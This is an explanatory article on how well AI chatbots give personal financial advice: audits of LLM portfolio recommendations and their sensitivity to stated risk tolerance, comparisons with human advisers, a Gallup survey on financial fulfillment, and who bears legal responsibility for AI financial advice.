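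The chatbots did best on general questions, such as how to pay off debt or how equity release lets older homeowners take cash out of their homes. Many of their errors involved facts that change. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that doesn't exist and a pension advice service that has closed. Copilot and Google's summaries quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention the UK, three of the five tools gave information that was useless to a British traveler.

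Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own tests of ChatGPT with web search on gave different results. Both objections are reasonable, and paid versions might also have done better. But people who use a free chatbot with its usual settings can get the same errors, and someone who asks for the best savings rate needs today's rate from a bank that offers it.

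## Whether the advice fits the person and stays the same

Advice can be sound in general and still wrong for the person who gets it. Putting 65% of your savings in diversified share funds is a sensible plan for many 35-year-olds, but not for one who needs the money for a house deposit next spring. A recommendation is suitable if it fits the client's age, income, time horizon (how long the money can stay invested), need for ready cash and attitude to risk. Many professional advisers have a legal duty to give suitable advice.

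Whether advice fits a client depends only partly on their attitude to risk. They may be willing to take risks they can't afford. For example, a retiree with small savings may want to put them all in stocks.

A 2026 audit found that LLMs base the mix of investments they recommend mostly on how much risk a client says they are willing to take. Another audit that year found that people often change their answer when asked about risk, and that the advice changes sharply when they do.

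### What the allocation depends on

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients and had four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4, build a portfolio for each. Each profile gave the client's age, income, savings, debt, dependents, education, marital status, investment experience, time horizon and one of four levels of risk tolerance, from "conservative" to "aggressive". The models had to divide the client's money among 20 products, including savings accounts, bonds, index funds, gold and crypto, and explain their choices.

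The researchers made the invented clients' main financial characteristics almost uncorrelated. In real life, 60-year-olds usually have more savings than 25-year-olds, which makes it hard to tell whether an adviser is responding to age or wealth. The drawback is that some of the invented clients must be very unusual, such as young people with tiny incomes and millions in savings.

Ross and Lo then fitted a statistical model that predicted each allocation from the client's profile, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. The contributions s add up to 1, and the sum of their squares shows how concentrated they are:

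FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

FC would be 0.1 (10 × 0.1²) if ten characteristics mattered equally, and 1 if only one mattered. For the share of money that GPT-4o put in stocks, risk tolerance contributed 88.2%. The square of 0.882 is 0.78, which matches the published FC to two decimal places, so the other characteristics added almost nothing to FC. The statistical model explained 88% of the variation in these allocations (the similarity to 88.2% is a coincidence), so it describes GPT-4o's behavior well.

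The table gives the contribution of risk tolerance for the two main types of investment.

| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |

Risk tolerance was the largest influence in every case here. For some other products, a different fact mattered most. Having an education goal was the largest influence for tax-advantaged accounts, which included a 529 college savings plan, and GPT-5.4 based the amount to keep in cash mainly on the client's liquid assets. Income had very little influence.

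It is debatable whether this is a fault. In the simplest textbook theory, two people should hold different shares of their savings in stocks only if their attitudes to risk differ. Ross and Lo cite Fieberg and colleagues, who found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate. But in life cycle theory, age and the security of a person's income also matter. Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for any client, but they argue that one answer shouldn't come close to determining it. Their argument is strong against GPT-4o but weaker against GPT-5.4, where facts other than risk attitude made up nearly half of the influence on stocks.

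LLMs also take the other facts into account. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, found that GPT, Gemini and Llama models all adjusted for age, wealth and investment experience, though to differing degrees. In the simulation described in the previous section, GPT-5.2's recommended equity share also fell after about age 45. Those prompts may often have omitted the writer's attitude to risk, which would give age more influence. Even so, Choukhmane and colleagues note that the decline was more gradual than in a typical target-date fund, which moves from stocks to bonds as retirement approaches.

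### What web search repaired

When web search was optional, the model almost never used it, so Ross and Lo ran a second version in which the models had to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions. All four then spread the money more widely. Risk tolerance also had less influence, most of all on GPT-4o's cash holdings, where its contribution fell from 82% to 42%. Its contribution to stock holdings changed by less than 10 percentage points in every model and rose in GPT-5.4 Mini.

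Search also made different clients' portfolios more alike in all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The average similarity for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means two clients get identical portfolios. Ross and Lo suggest the search results drew the models toward the same current products.

GPT-5.4's explanations became more personal with search, even though its portfolios became less so. Two AI models from other companies compared its explanations with and without search for 100 clients. They judged that the reasoning fitted the client better with search 37% of the time and without search about 3% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

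### The same person, asked twice

If one answer largely determines the portfolio, the advice is only as steady as that answer. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of real answers to measure how steady it is. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four options from "substantial" risk to none. Among the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different option the second time.

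The financial crisis came between the two interviews, so some people presumably had good reason to change their minds. But a laboratory study in Basel and Berlin had similar results over six months without a crisis. In that study, 36% of 171 people moved by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Bakshi and colleagues then described 800 of the American households to seven models and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They described each household twice, once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, and kept age, education, income and wealth at their 2007 values. The table shows the average change in the recommendation, in percentage points.

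| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The last column shows that randomness in the models explains little of the change. Rewording the prompt also made little difference, even when the new wording told the model it was a fiduciary who must act in the client's best interest.

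The advice was least steady for young people, moving by 20 points on average for clients under 40 and by 10 for those 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and their changes also shifted the advice more, because the models limit how much stock they recommend to older clients whatever those clients answer.

Besides the risk answer, these profiles gave the models few facts and no time horizon. A fuller description might have made the advice somewhat more consistent.

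### One client, two portfolios

One sample client in the study is 46, has a high school diploma, earns $43,000 a year and has $37,000 in savings, investments and retirement accounts. The client chooses "average financial risks" when asked about risk. Suppose the same client chooses the next option down on another day, which is being unwilling to take any financial risk.

Bakshi and colleagues don't publish the models' replies for this client, but their averages allow a good estimate. The models' average recommendation for clients who refused all risk was about 4% in stocks. Moving such clients up one option, to average risk, raised the recommendation by about 40 percentage points, which would bring it to roughly 44%.

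| Client's answer | Recommended in stocks | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Average financial risks | about 44% | about $16,300 |
| No financial risks | about 4% | about $1,500 |

The client's finances are the same in both cases, but if stock prices halved, the first portfolio would lose about $8,100 and the second about $700. Over 20 good years for stocks, the second would miss nearly all of the growth.

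The advice should move to some extent, since the answer does carry information. To estimate how far, the researchers used a standard formula for the weight that an unreliable answer deserves:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the answer's reliability, which they took from the correlation of 0.47 between the 2007 and 2009 answers. R², the share of the variation in answers that age, income and the other facts can predict, was 0.21. λ is therefore 0.26 ÷ 0.79, or 0.33. This means an adviser should treat a change of one option as a real change of about a third of an option. For the sample client, the 40-point gap would shrink to roughly 13 points.

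By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. The estimate treats every change between 2007 and 2009 as noise and assumes that a model shows its full response to a client's attitude when told that the answer is very reliable. If the true reliability were 0.8, higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right and the other six would still move their advice 1.3 to 1.5 times too far. The wide swings in advice are therefore well established, but the share that is excessive is less certain. The study didn't measure whether anyone would end up worse off.

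### Asking the client before advising

Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that answers to the risk question are unreliable. This reduced the swings, but partly by moving everyone toward a middling portfolio. Clients who had refused all risk now got 22% in stocks instead of 4%. That might be an improvement for someone who ticked the wrong box, but it goes against the clear instruction of someone who meant it.

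Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the models received a client's previous answer and a new one that differed by one option. When they gave advice immediately, the change moved the recommended stock percentage by 33.5 points on average. In another version, the adviser first asked which answer was right and whether the change was deliberate. When the client said the old answer still held, the recommendation differed by only 1.9 points from the one for a client whose answer had never changed. When the client confirmed the change, the recommendation moved by 36.8 points, slightly more than without the question.

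All seven models could therefore tell a mistake from a real change once the client explained it. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well as a conversation.

This is a best case, though. The researchers supplied the question, so the test doesn't show that an AI assistant would ask it unprompted. An assistant also needs a record of the earlier answer to notice a change. And the scripted clients knew exactly what they wanted, while a real person wavering between two options may not know which is right.

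### Why a single answer looks fine

A user who reads one answer sees a plausible portfolio and an explanation that mentions their circumstances. To notice how little their income affects the portfolio, and how much their answer to the risk question does, they would have to change each one in the prompt and compare the results, which few people have any reason to do.

An AI model's explanation can make generic advice look tailored. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the German research institute SAFE, tested leading models on the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, each in its own language. The models' explanations mentioned local conditions, but their advice was nearly the same for every country. The advice also didn't account for what a household owned and owed, even when the prompt included those details.

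Asking the same question again doesn't help a user check the advice, because the same prompt usually gets the same answer. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, a June 2026 audit, presented 1,000 invented clients to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each. Depending on the model, 83% to 92% of clients got the same recommendation all five times. Getting the same answer again would probably make a user more confident, but it only shows that the model responds consistently to the same words.

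Asking a different model reveals somewhat more. The three models agreed on about 73% of the clients in that audit. In one disagreement, Claude recommended riskier portfolios for education savings than for retirement, while the other two did the opposite. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini agreed with each other on 94% of clients, and two models can easily make the same mistake.

Users' impressions of an AI adviser don't reliably reflect the quality of its advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* that people preferred an extroverted AI adviser and trusted it more, even though it gave worse advice.

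### Whether human advisers tailor better

Human advisers don't tailor their advice much either. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied the records of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. The client characteristics in the data, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income and occupation, together explained only 12% of the variation in how much of their portfolios clients held in stocks. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%.

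The advisers did respond to risk tolerance, with the least risk-tolerant clients holding 40% in stocks on average and the most tolerant holding 80%. But the share in stocks also depended heavily on the adviser. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed it by 20 percentage points, and an adviser's own portfolio strongly predicted what their clients held.

Advisers may know things about their clients that aren't in the records, or cautious people may choose cautious advisers. To test whether this explained the differences between clients' portfolios, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to switch because their adviser died, retired or resigned. Their portfolios moved toward those of the new adviser's other clients, so at least part of the difference came from the advisers. The 12% probably still understates how much advisers tailor their advice, since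 no database holds everything that comes up in a meeting.

*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) compares human and AI advice more directly. In the study, 190 professional advisers and nine LLMs chose from seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the AI setups responded less to differences between clients than the advisers did, and put more clients in cautious portfolios. The human advisers showed signs of projecting their own preferences onto clients. An earlier version of the study, *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), found that advisers who held more stocks themselves also reported more stocks in their real clients' portfolios.

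This seems to conflict with the finding that LLMs react too strongly to clients' answers. Bakshi and colleagues cite a study by Rumpf and colleagues in which an LLM responded about three times as strongly as human advisers did to clients' stated risk tolerance. The results probably differ because the King's study described clients' lives and finances and left the adviser to judge their attitude to risk. LLMs may follow a stated risk tolerance closely but make less use of other details.

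The evidence on human advisers therefore undermines the idea that a person would necessarily tailor the advice better, but it doesn't show that the AI advice is suitable. Human advisers tend to rely too much on their own tastes, while LLMs tend to rely too much on one of the client's answers. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests on the 0-to-10 scale, GPT-6.1 Sol would give no stocks to a client who refused all risk, whereas the most cautious Canadian clients held 40% in stocks. Neither allocation is obviously right for a 30-year-old who is nervous about markets.

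A human adviser can at least ask what the client meant, but none of these studies measured how often advisers do so.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models take more of the client's circumstances into account. Risk tolerance's contribution to the stock allocation fell from 88% in GPT-4o to 55% in GPT-5.4. In the June 2026 audit, time horizon also strongly influenced all three models, while the client's goal, income and age had smaller effects. That audit offered only three portfolios, so finer differences are hard to see. GPT-5.4's portfolios were also more alike across clients than GPT-4o's, so considering more facts did not lead to more individual advice. In the King's study, one GPT-5.2 setup closely matched the human advisers' overall spread of recommendations, but that doesn't show that each client got a suitable portfolio.

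In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues tested more recent models than the other audits had, and a change in the risk answer still moved the models' advice by 24 to 35 points. Nobody has run the same test on older models, so it is unknown whether newer models handle an unreliable answer better or worse.

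## What the survey can and cannot say about human advisers

Americans who use a financial adviser are more likely to be financially fulfilled than those who don't. Gallup found that the link held after it adjusted for age, gender, income and net worth, and Edward Jones treats it as a sign that advice works. Advice may well work for many people, but Gallup interviewed everyone only once, so the survey can't separate the effect of advice from differences that already existed between people who use advisers and people who don't.

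### The sponsor's interest and its argument

Edward Jones, which commissioned the research, sells financial advice. Chubak, its head of wealth management, told InvestmentNews that he saw real positives in the gap between people's willingness to use AI and their worries about its limits. The firm also has a stake in the fulfillment score, because it plans to measure its clients' fulfillment and calls this "foundational to how we demonstrate the impact of our advice".

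Chubak rejects the idea of a contest between human advisers and AI. He calls AI a great tool that typically saves the firm's advisers about four hours of administrative work a week. He thinks fulfillment comes from the experience of getting good advice, being able to act on it and going back to it later. This is reasonable, because good advice about emergency savings doesn't help someone who never opens the account. However, Gallup hasn't reported whether advisers' clients follow through more often than people who ask a chatbot.

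The firm's other research on the subject is weaker. For Edward Jones' *More Human, Not Less* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 201 financial advisers, and 68% said that building and keeping clients' trust over the long term requires a human touch. But advisers have a stake in whether clients need them. Their reports about clients are more informative, and 38% said that clients compare the advice they receive from advisers with what they find online or get from AI.

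On August 18, 12 days after Chubak's comments appeared, Edward Jones (2026) announced a service that will combine a digital investment platform and self-serve tools with access to human guidance. A small group of its staff can use it now, and the firm plans a wider release in mid-2027. The announcement cites Gallup's finding that only 5% of Gen Z and 10% of millennials are fulfilled. With this service, the firm gains if people believe they need some human help, but not if they believe they should avoid technology.

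### How Gallup measures financial fulfillment

Gallup used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to move together, and found four components among its 37 items.

| Component | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Financial alignment and freedom | 19 | Being able to pay an unexpected $10,000 expense |
| Absence of negative emotion | 7 | Not feeling shame about money in the past 30 days |
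| Financial confidence | 6 | Having a clear plan for one's finances |
| Positive emotion | 5 | Feeling gratitude about money in the past 30 days |

An answer counts as favorable if it is one of the two best options on a five-point scale. People with 30 or more favorable answers are "fulfilled", those with 10 or fewer are "stressed", and everyone in between is "conflicted". Gallup says that counting answers avoids an arbitrary cut on a continuous score, but the cutoffs of 30 and 10 are fairly arbitrary too.

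The sponsor's headline numbers depend on the cut-offs. Edward Jones reports that 83% of adults experience financial stress, strain or uncertainty, counting both the "conflicted" and "stressed" groups. That figure includes people who gave favorable answers to 29 of the 37 items.

The score correlates at 0.87 with the Financial Well-Being Scale of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores always rise and fall together. Gallup's 37 items include all 10 CFPB items, so the two scores were bound to agree to a large extent, and the correlation is not strong support for the new measure. The first component alone correlates at 0.98 with the CFPB scale. Gallup's main addition is the questions about emotions and confidence.

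Those additions make the score a better predictor of general well-being than the CFPB scale (a correlation of 0.71 versus 0.60). Gallup concludes that the emotional side of money matters. It probably does, though part of the improvement may come from overlapping questions. The well-being score includes people's ratings of their mental health, and the fulfillment score includes how often money makes them feel depressed or hopeless.

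### The link with advisers

Among people who sought guidance, 60% of fulfilled people had used a financial adviser in the past year, compared with 33% of conflicted people and 14% of stressed people. Fulfilled people are also older and richer, so Gallup adjusted for age, gender, net worth and household income. Advisers still had the strongest positive association with fulfillment of all the sources of guidance.

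In a second adjusted analysis, of confidence in each source, confidence in advisers again had the strongest positive relationship with fulfillment, while confidence in AI had, in Gallup's words, "no impact". But a survey like this one can show only that confidence in AI and fulfillment aren't associated, which is a weaker finding than no impact. The result also concerns what people think of AI's expertise, so it doesn't show whether using AI helps them.

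Gallup doesn't publish the size of any of these adjusted associations, so even the strongest could be weak. Readers can't tell whether the 46-point gap between fulfilled and stressed people shrinks to 30 points or to 3 once Gallup compares people with similar finances.

### Why the link doesn't show that advisers help

Stressed people were more than twice as likely as fulfilled people to ask relatives for guidance, but it would be odd to conclude from this that asking relatives causes financial stress. People in trouble turn to their families, and people who are doing well may likewise turn to advisers.

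Edward Jones reports that 32% of adviser clients are fulfilled, compared with 12% of everyone else, and age explains part of this 20-point gap. Among all baby boomers, about 39% used an adviser and 31% are fulfilled, while for Gen Z the figures are 11% and 5%. If advisers had no effect, so that clients and non-clients of the same generation were equally likely to be fulfilled, age alone would still produce a gap of 5 or 6 points. This estimate assumes that the four generations from Gen Z to the boomers are equal in size, and it gives fulfillment rates of about 19% for clients and just under 14% for everyone else. Income would add to the gap, since 37% of people in households earning $175,000 or more are fulfilled, compared with 3% in those earning under $35,000.

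Gallup's adjustment deals with much of this, but it leaves out other differences. Its controls would treat two 50-year-olds as identical if they earn the same and are each worth $400,000, even if one has nearly all of it in a house and the other has it in investment accounts. Advisers who charge a percentage of the money they manage will want the second person as a client. That person can also cover a $10,000 expense easily and will probably worry less.

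People with and without advisers probably also differ in how organized they are. Those who pay bills on time and keep track of their accounts may be more likely both to hire an adviser and to feel in control. Gallup asked people to rate their own creditworthiness, which is a rough indicator of how organized they are. These ratings correlate more strongly with fulfillment (0.51) than net worth (0.46) or income (0.41) does. Gallup adjusted for creditworthiness when it studied fulfillment and health, but doesn't list it among the controls in the adviser analysis. Including it wouldn't settle the matter, since good advice might improve a client's credit and the adjustment would then hide a real benefit.

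Recent bad luck, such as losing a job or having a relative in the hospital, could matter too. It correlates with lower fulfillment (−0.27) but hardly at all with net worth (−0.04), so adjusting for net worth doesn't account for it. Someone who has just lost a job is also unlikely to start paying for an adviser.

It is also unclear whether people hired advisers before or after their finances improved. Thirty-eight percent of fulfilled people reported a recent increase in their wealth, compared with 7% of stressed people. Advisers might have helped produce some of those gains. But people who inherit money or sell a business often hire an adviser afterward, and they would feel better about money even without one.

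The fulfillment score includes some of what advisers sell. Advisers routinely write financial plans, and "I have a clear plan" is one of the 37 items. InvestmentNews' *Amid volatility, Americans stay optimistic* describes another Edward Jones study, in which 77% of people who regularly used an adviser had a financial plan, compared with 57% of those who managed their own money. Having a plan and feeling confident are both good, but neither proves that a person's finances are in better shape. The six confidence items are too few to explain the whole gap, but they could determine whether someone reaches the 30 favorable answers needed to count as fulfilled, since that allows only seven misses.

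Gallup's wording changed over the summer. In June, Gallup put its figures on adviser use under the heading "Trusted Financial Advice Can Aid Fulfillment". In August, Kemp cautioned that the results don't mean fulfillment is "simply a product of working with a financial advisor", which fits the evidence better. Edward Jones makes the strongest claim, that an adviser's guidance "can be the difference between ongoing stress and growing confidence" for people in the conflicted group.

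### What independent research has found against advisers

Researchers have studied human advice for decades, often with better data than a survey can provide, and many of their findings are unflattering. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) describes a study in which trained people posed as clients and visited real US advisers. Some presented portfolios held entirely in their employer's stock, some chased whichever funds had recently done well, and some already held a sensible mix of cheap index funds.

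Advisers encouraged clients who chased returns, a habit that generates fees. They also tried to move clients from cheap index funds to actively managed funds with higher fees. But they did give useful advice when it was also profitable, according to *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024), a research review co-written by one of the same economists. For example, a client with only company stock needs to buy other investments, and the adviser earns money on the purchase.

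ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) puts the cost of such conflicts of interest at $17 billion a year for Americans, with individual returns about 1 percentage point lower. One point sounds small, but $100,000 grows to about $574,000 over 30 years at 6% a year and to only $432,000 at 5%. The estimate says less about whether people should avoid advisers, since many of them might have done worse alone.

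Honest advisers can evidently give expensive advice because they believe in it, so conflicts of interest aren't the only problem. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. They traded often, chased returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive funds. Their net returns were similar to their clients', trailing benchmark portfolios by about 3% a year, according to Reuter and Schoar. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress.

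Outright misconduct is less common but more serious. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of US advisers had misconduct on their records, and more than 15% did at some of the largest firms. About a third of advisers with misconduct records were repeat offenders. A 2016 draft of the paper, which used data on 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015, reported a median settlement of $40,000. It also found that about half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year.

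The 7% is the share of advisers with any such record, so the share of clients who suffer misconduct in a given year must be much lower. But the records miss misconduct that clients never noticed. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary investors and in counties with older and less educated populations, where people may be least likely to spot it. Advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and the records are public, so it is worth looking an adviser up before hiring one.

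### Where advisers seem to help

Whether a bad adviser is worse than no adviser depends on what the client would do alone. Reuter and Schoar center their review on this comparison. People who know little about investing have the most to gain from advice, even if it is somewhat self-interested, but they are also the least able to tell when it is bad.

One example is Reuter's study with Chalmers of employees in Oregon's public universities. They compared employees who had a broker with others who were equally likely to want one but had none. Those with a broker paid higher fees but took much more stock market risk, which tends to pay off over a career. Many of those without one had left their retirement savings in the plan's default, a money market fund, which is safe but grows slowly. The plan later offered new members target-date funds, which took about as much risk as the brokers' portfolios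 and earned higher risk-adjusted returns after fees. So the brokers were useful compared with a money market default but not compared with a target-date default.

A rule change in Canada provides similar evidence. In 2001, regulators in five of the ten provinces imposed stricter requirements on advisers who sold mutual funds, and some households lost access to advice. Compared with the other provinces, the share of households using an adviser fell by 3 percentage points, and the share owning any mutual funds fell by 2.3 points. If lost advice was the only reason for the drop in ownership, about three-quarters of the households that lost an adviser ended up with no mutual funds. Because regulators chose who was affected, the drop can't be explained by well-off people being more likely to hire advisers.

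Other studies of advisers have mixed results. Advised investors in the Netherlands spread their money more widely than people who invested alone, and US brokers seem to help clients avoid some taxes. But at a Swiss bank, the trades that advisers suggested did worse than the trades the same clients chose for themselves. Comparing trades by the same people removes most differences between clients, which makes this one of the more convincing results against advisers, although the data are from 2002 to 2005.

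A survey can miss the benefit of financial advice when the people who seek it start out behind. Hung and Yoong found little sign in survey data that members of US retirement plans did better if they sought advice. In their later online experiment, people had to divide up an imaginary portfolio. Those who knew less about finance were more likely to ask for advice, and receiving it improved their choices. Gallup's survey probably has the opposite problem, since adviser clients there mostly start out ahead.

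Nearly all of this research is about investing. Studies of fund returns don't measure the other help advisers give, such as talking clients out of selling in a crash or getting a couple to agree on a budget. But advisers may tailor their advice less than people assume, as the Canadian records in the previous section suggest.

### What would show that advice makes people better off

Edward Jones aims to help 80% of its "engaged" clients improve their fulfillment by 2030. Meeting that goal wouldn't show that its advice works. Fulfillment is higher among older people, so some clients' scores may rise with age, and a strong stock market would lift many more. Even if scores only moved up and down at random, about half the clients would improve. Clients who stay engaged are also likely to be the satisfied ones.

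A randomized trial would avoid these problems. Researchers would recruit people who have no adviser and draw lots to decide who gets the offer of a free one. They would then follow both groups for several years, including those who turned the offer down, since dropping them would bring back the difference between people who want advice and people who don't. The effect on those who take advice because of the offer is

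(average outcome with the offer − average outcome without it) ÷ (share using an adviser with the offer − share using one without it)

For example, if the group with the offer saved $800 more on average, and 55% of them used an adviser compared with 15% of the others, advice would have added $2,000 ($800 ÷ 0.40) for each person who used an adviser because of the offer. This calculation assumes that the offer affects savings only through the advice.

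The same trial could include a group that gets help from AI, but that is harder to arrange because anyone in the other groups can open a free chatbot. The researchers would have to offer something most people don't already have, such as a paid assistant with a well-designed financial prompt. Given what happened in Oregon, they would also need a group that gets a good default investment and no advice.

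The outcomes should come mostly from account records of fees, debts, emergency savings and how widely people spread their investments. The 10 CFPB items could cover how people feel about their finances, since none of them is about having a plan.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the offer raises adviser use by 40 percentage points, and advice raises the fulfilled share of those additional users by 5 points. The fulfilled share of the whole group would then rise by 2 points, from 16% to 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the researchers would need about 5,500 people in each group, more than Gallup interviewed in the whole US survey. Using the full score instead of the three categories would reduce the number of people needed.

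Gallup could more cheaply interview the same panel members again in a year or two to see whether people who hire an adviser, or start asking AI, become more fulfilled than similar people who don't. An inheritance could still cause both the hiring and the improvement, so this would be weaker evidence than a trial. Edward Jones could run a trial of its hybrid service, which it hasn't yet released to the public. If more people want early access than it can serve, it could choose among them at random and compare the finances of those chosen with the finances of those still waiting.

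## Who is responsible when AI's financial advice is wrong

People who lose money by following a chatbot's advice will usually bear the loss themselves. In Morga's story on the Gallup survey, the financial planner Bobbi Rebell objected that "There's no AI that is a fiduciary." A fiduciary is legally required to act in the client's best interest. The CFP Board, the private body that certifies financial planners, made the same objection in its summary of the story and added that AI doesn't fully understand a person's situation and goals.

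ChatGPT and Claude probably have no fiduciary duty to their users, though no US court appears to have ruled on the question. Most of the other sources people consult about money have no such duty either, but a company that gives advice through software can have one.

### Which human advisers have a duty

In the US, an adviser's duty depends on their registration and the service they provide. Clients can't tell from the title "financial adviser" which duty applies.

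| Who gives the advice | Standard | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Registered investment adviser | Fiduciary duty throughout the relationship | Investment Advisers Act of 1940 |
| Broker | The customer's best interest at the time of a recommendation | Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020 |
| Certified financial planner | Fiduciary duty when giving a client financial advice | The CFP Board's code of ethics |

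The Advisers Act prohibits advisers from defrauding their clients, and the Supreme Court recognized in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) that they owe their clients a fiduciary duty. According to a 2019 interpretation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, advisers must understand a client's goals well enough to give suitable advice and must not put their own interests first. They can still have conflicts of interest if they disclose them fully enough for the client to consent, which is one reason the duty doesn't guarantee good advice.

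Brokers must also put the customer's interests ahead of their own when they recommend an investment, but they usually have no duty to monitor it afterward. Edward Jones, which sponsored the survey, is registered as both a broker and an investment adviser, so its clients don't all have the same protection.

Morga writes that certified planners have a legal responsibility to give the most fitting advice. The certification itself imposes a professional duty rather than a legal one. The CFP Board can revoke the certification but can't make a planner compensate a client. Many planners also work for registered investment advisers, where the federal duty applies too.

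Relatives, friends and most authors have no such duty. The Advisers Act covers only those who advise on securities as a business and for compensation, and it excludes genuine newspapers and teachers whose advice is incidental to their work. So although AI sounds more expert than most relatives, it is in the same legal position as most other sources of advice.

### How robo-advisers fit the law

The company that runs a computer program can be a fiduciary, although the program itself can't. Robo-advisers typically register as investment advisers, and SEC staff confirmed in 2017 guidance that they have the same fiduciary obligations as human advisers. The staff told them to explain how their algorithms work and to ask clients enough questions to give suitable advice.

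The SEC has enforced those obligations. In 2022, three subsidiaries of the brokerage firm Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges over their robo-adviser. According to the SEC, they hadn't told clients that the portfolios' large cash holdings would lower returns in most market conditions while earning money for Schwab. Rebell's sentence is literally true of robo-advisers too, but the company that runs the robo-adviser is a fiduciary to its clients.

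### Whether an AI assistant is an investment adviser

OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same duty if the Advisers Act covered their assistants. To meet the Act's definition of an adviser, a company must advise others about securities, do so as a business and receive compensation for it.

There is a good case that AI assistants meet all three. SEC staff wrote in a 1987 release that people are in the business if they give specific advice about securities more than rarely, and that compensation includes any economic benefit. ChatGPT can recommend funds to anyone who asks, and many users pay for it. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for questions about budgeting, investments and other financial matters.

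The companies can argue that they sell a general-purpose tool and don't present themselves as advisers. Their subscribers pay for help with everything from coding to recipes. Many money questions also fall outside the Act, because advice on a budget, a credit card or a tax return isn't advice about securities.

They could also rely on the exclusion for publishers. The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of several offenses. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed him to keep publishing his newsletters because they gave all subscribers the same impersonal advice. The exclusion covers genuine publications of "general and regular circulation", which the Court contrasted with advice tailored to a particular client.

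A chatbot's answer fits that exclusion poorly because it is private, responds to one person's question, and often takes into account their age, savings and plans. Audits have found that the tailoring can be minimal, but the advice still goes to one person, unlike a newsletter. An AI company might do better with a free-speech defense, since three of the justices in *Lowe* would have decided the case on that ground.

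The companies' stronger argument is therefore that investment advice isn't their business, but that argument weakens as they build products for managing money. There is also a policy argument for leaving assistants outside the Act. A company with full fiduciary duties might stop answering investment questions, and people who can't afford an adviser would then lose a mostly sound source of advice. But human advisers can fairly object to a competitor that gives similar advice without the same obligations.

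### What users agree to

OpenAI and Anthropic both put the responsibility on the user. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which were still in force in July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Users must not treat answers as a substitute for professional advice | Users must not rely on Claude to trade securities or get advice on financial products |
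| Most the company will pay | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration or small claims court, unless the user opts out of arbitration within 30 days | State or federal courts in San Francisco |

Taken literally, Anthropic's wording means that someone who asks Claude which index fund to buy and then buys it has broken the terms. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses and legal costs from any breach, though the company seems very unlikely to pursue a customer over such a purchase. These terms predate Claude's personal finance feature, and Anthropic can override them with special terms for particular features.

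OpenAI is more explicit about its legal status. *Finances in ChatGPT*, a help page for its finance feature, states that ChatGPT is neither a fiduciary nor a registered investment adviser or broker. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, describe its financial plugins and its product for financial firms as informational only.

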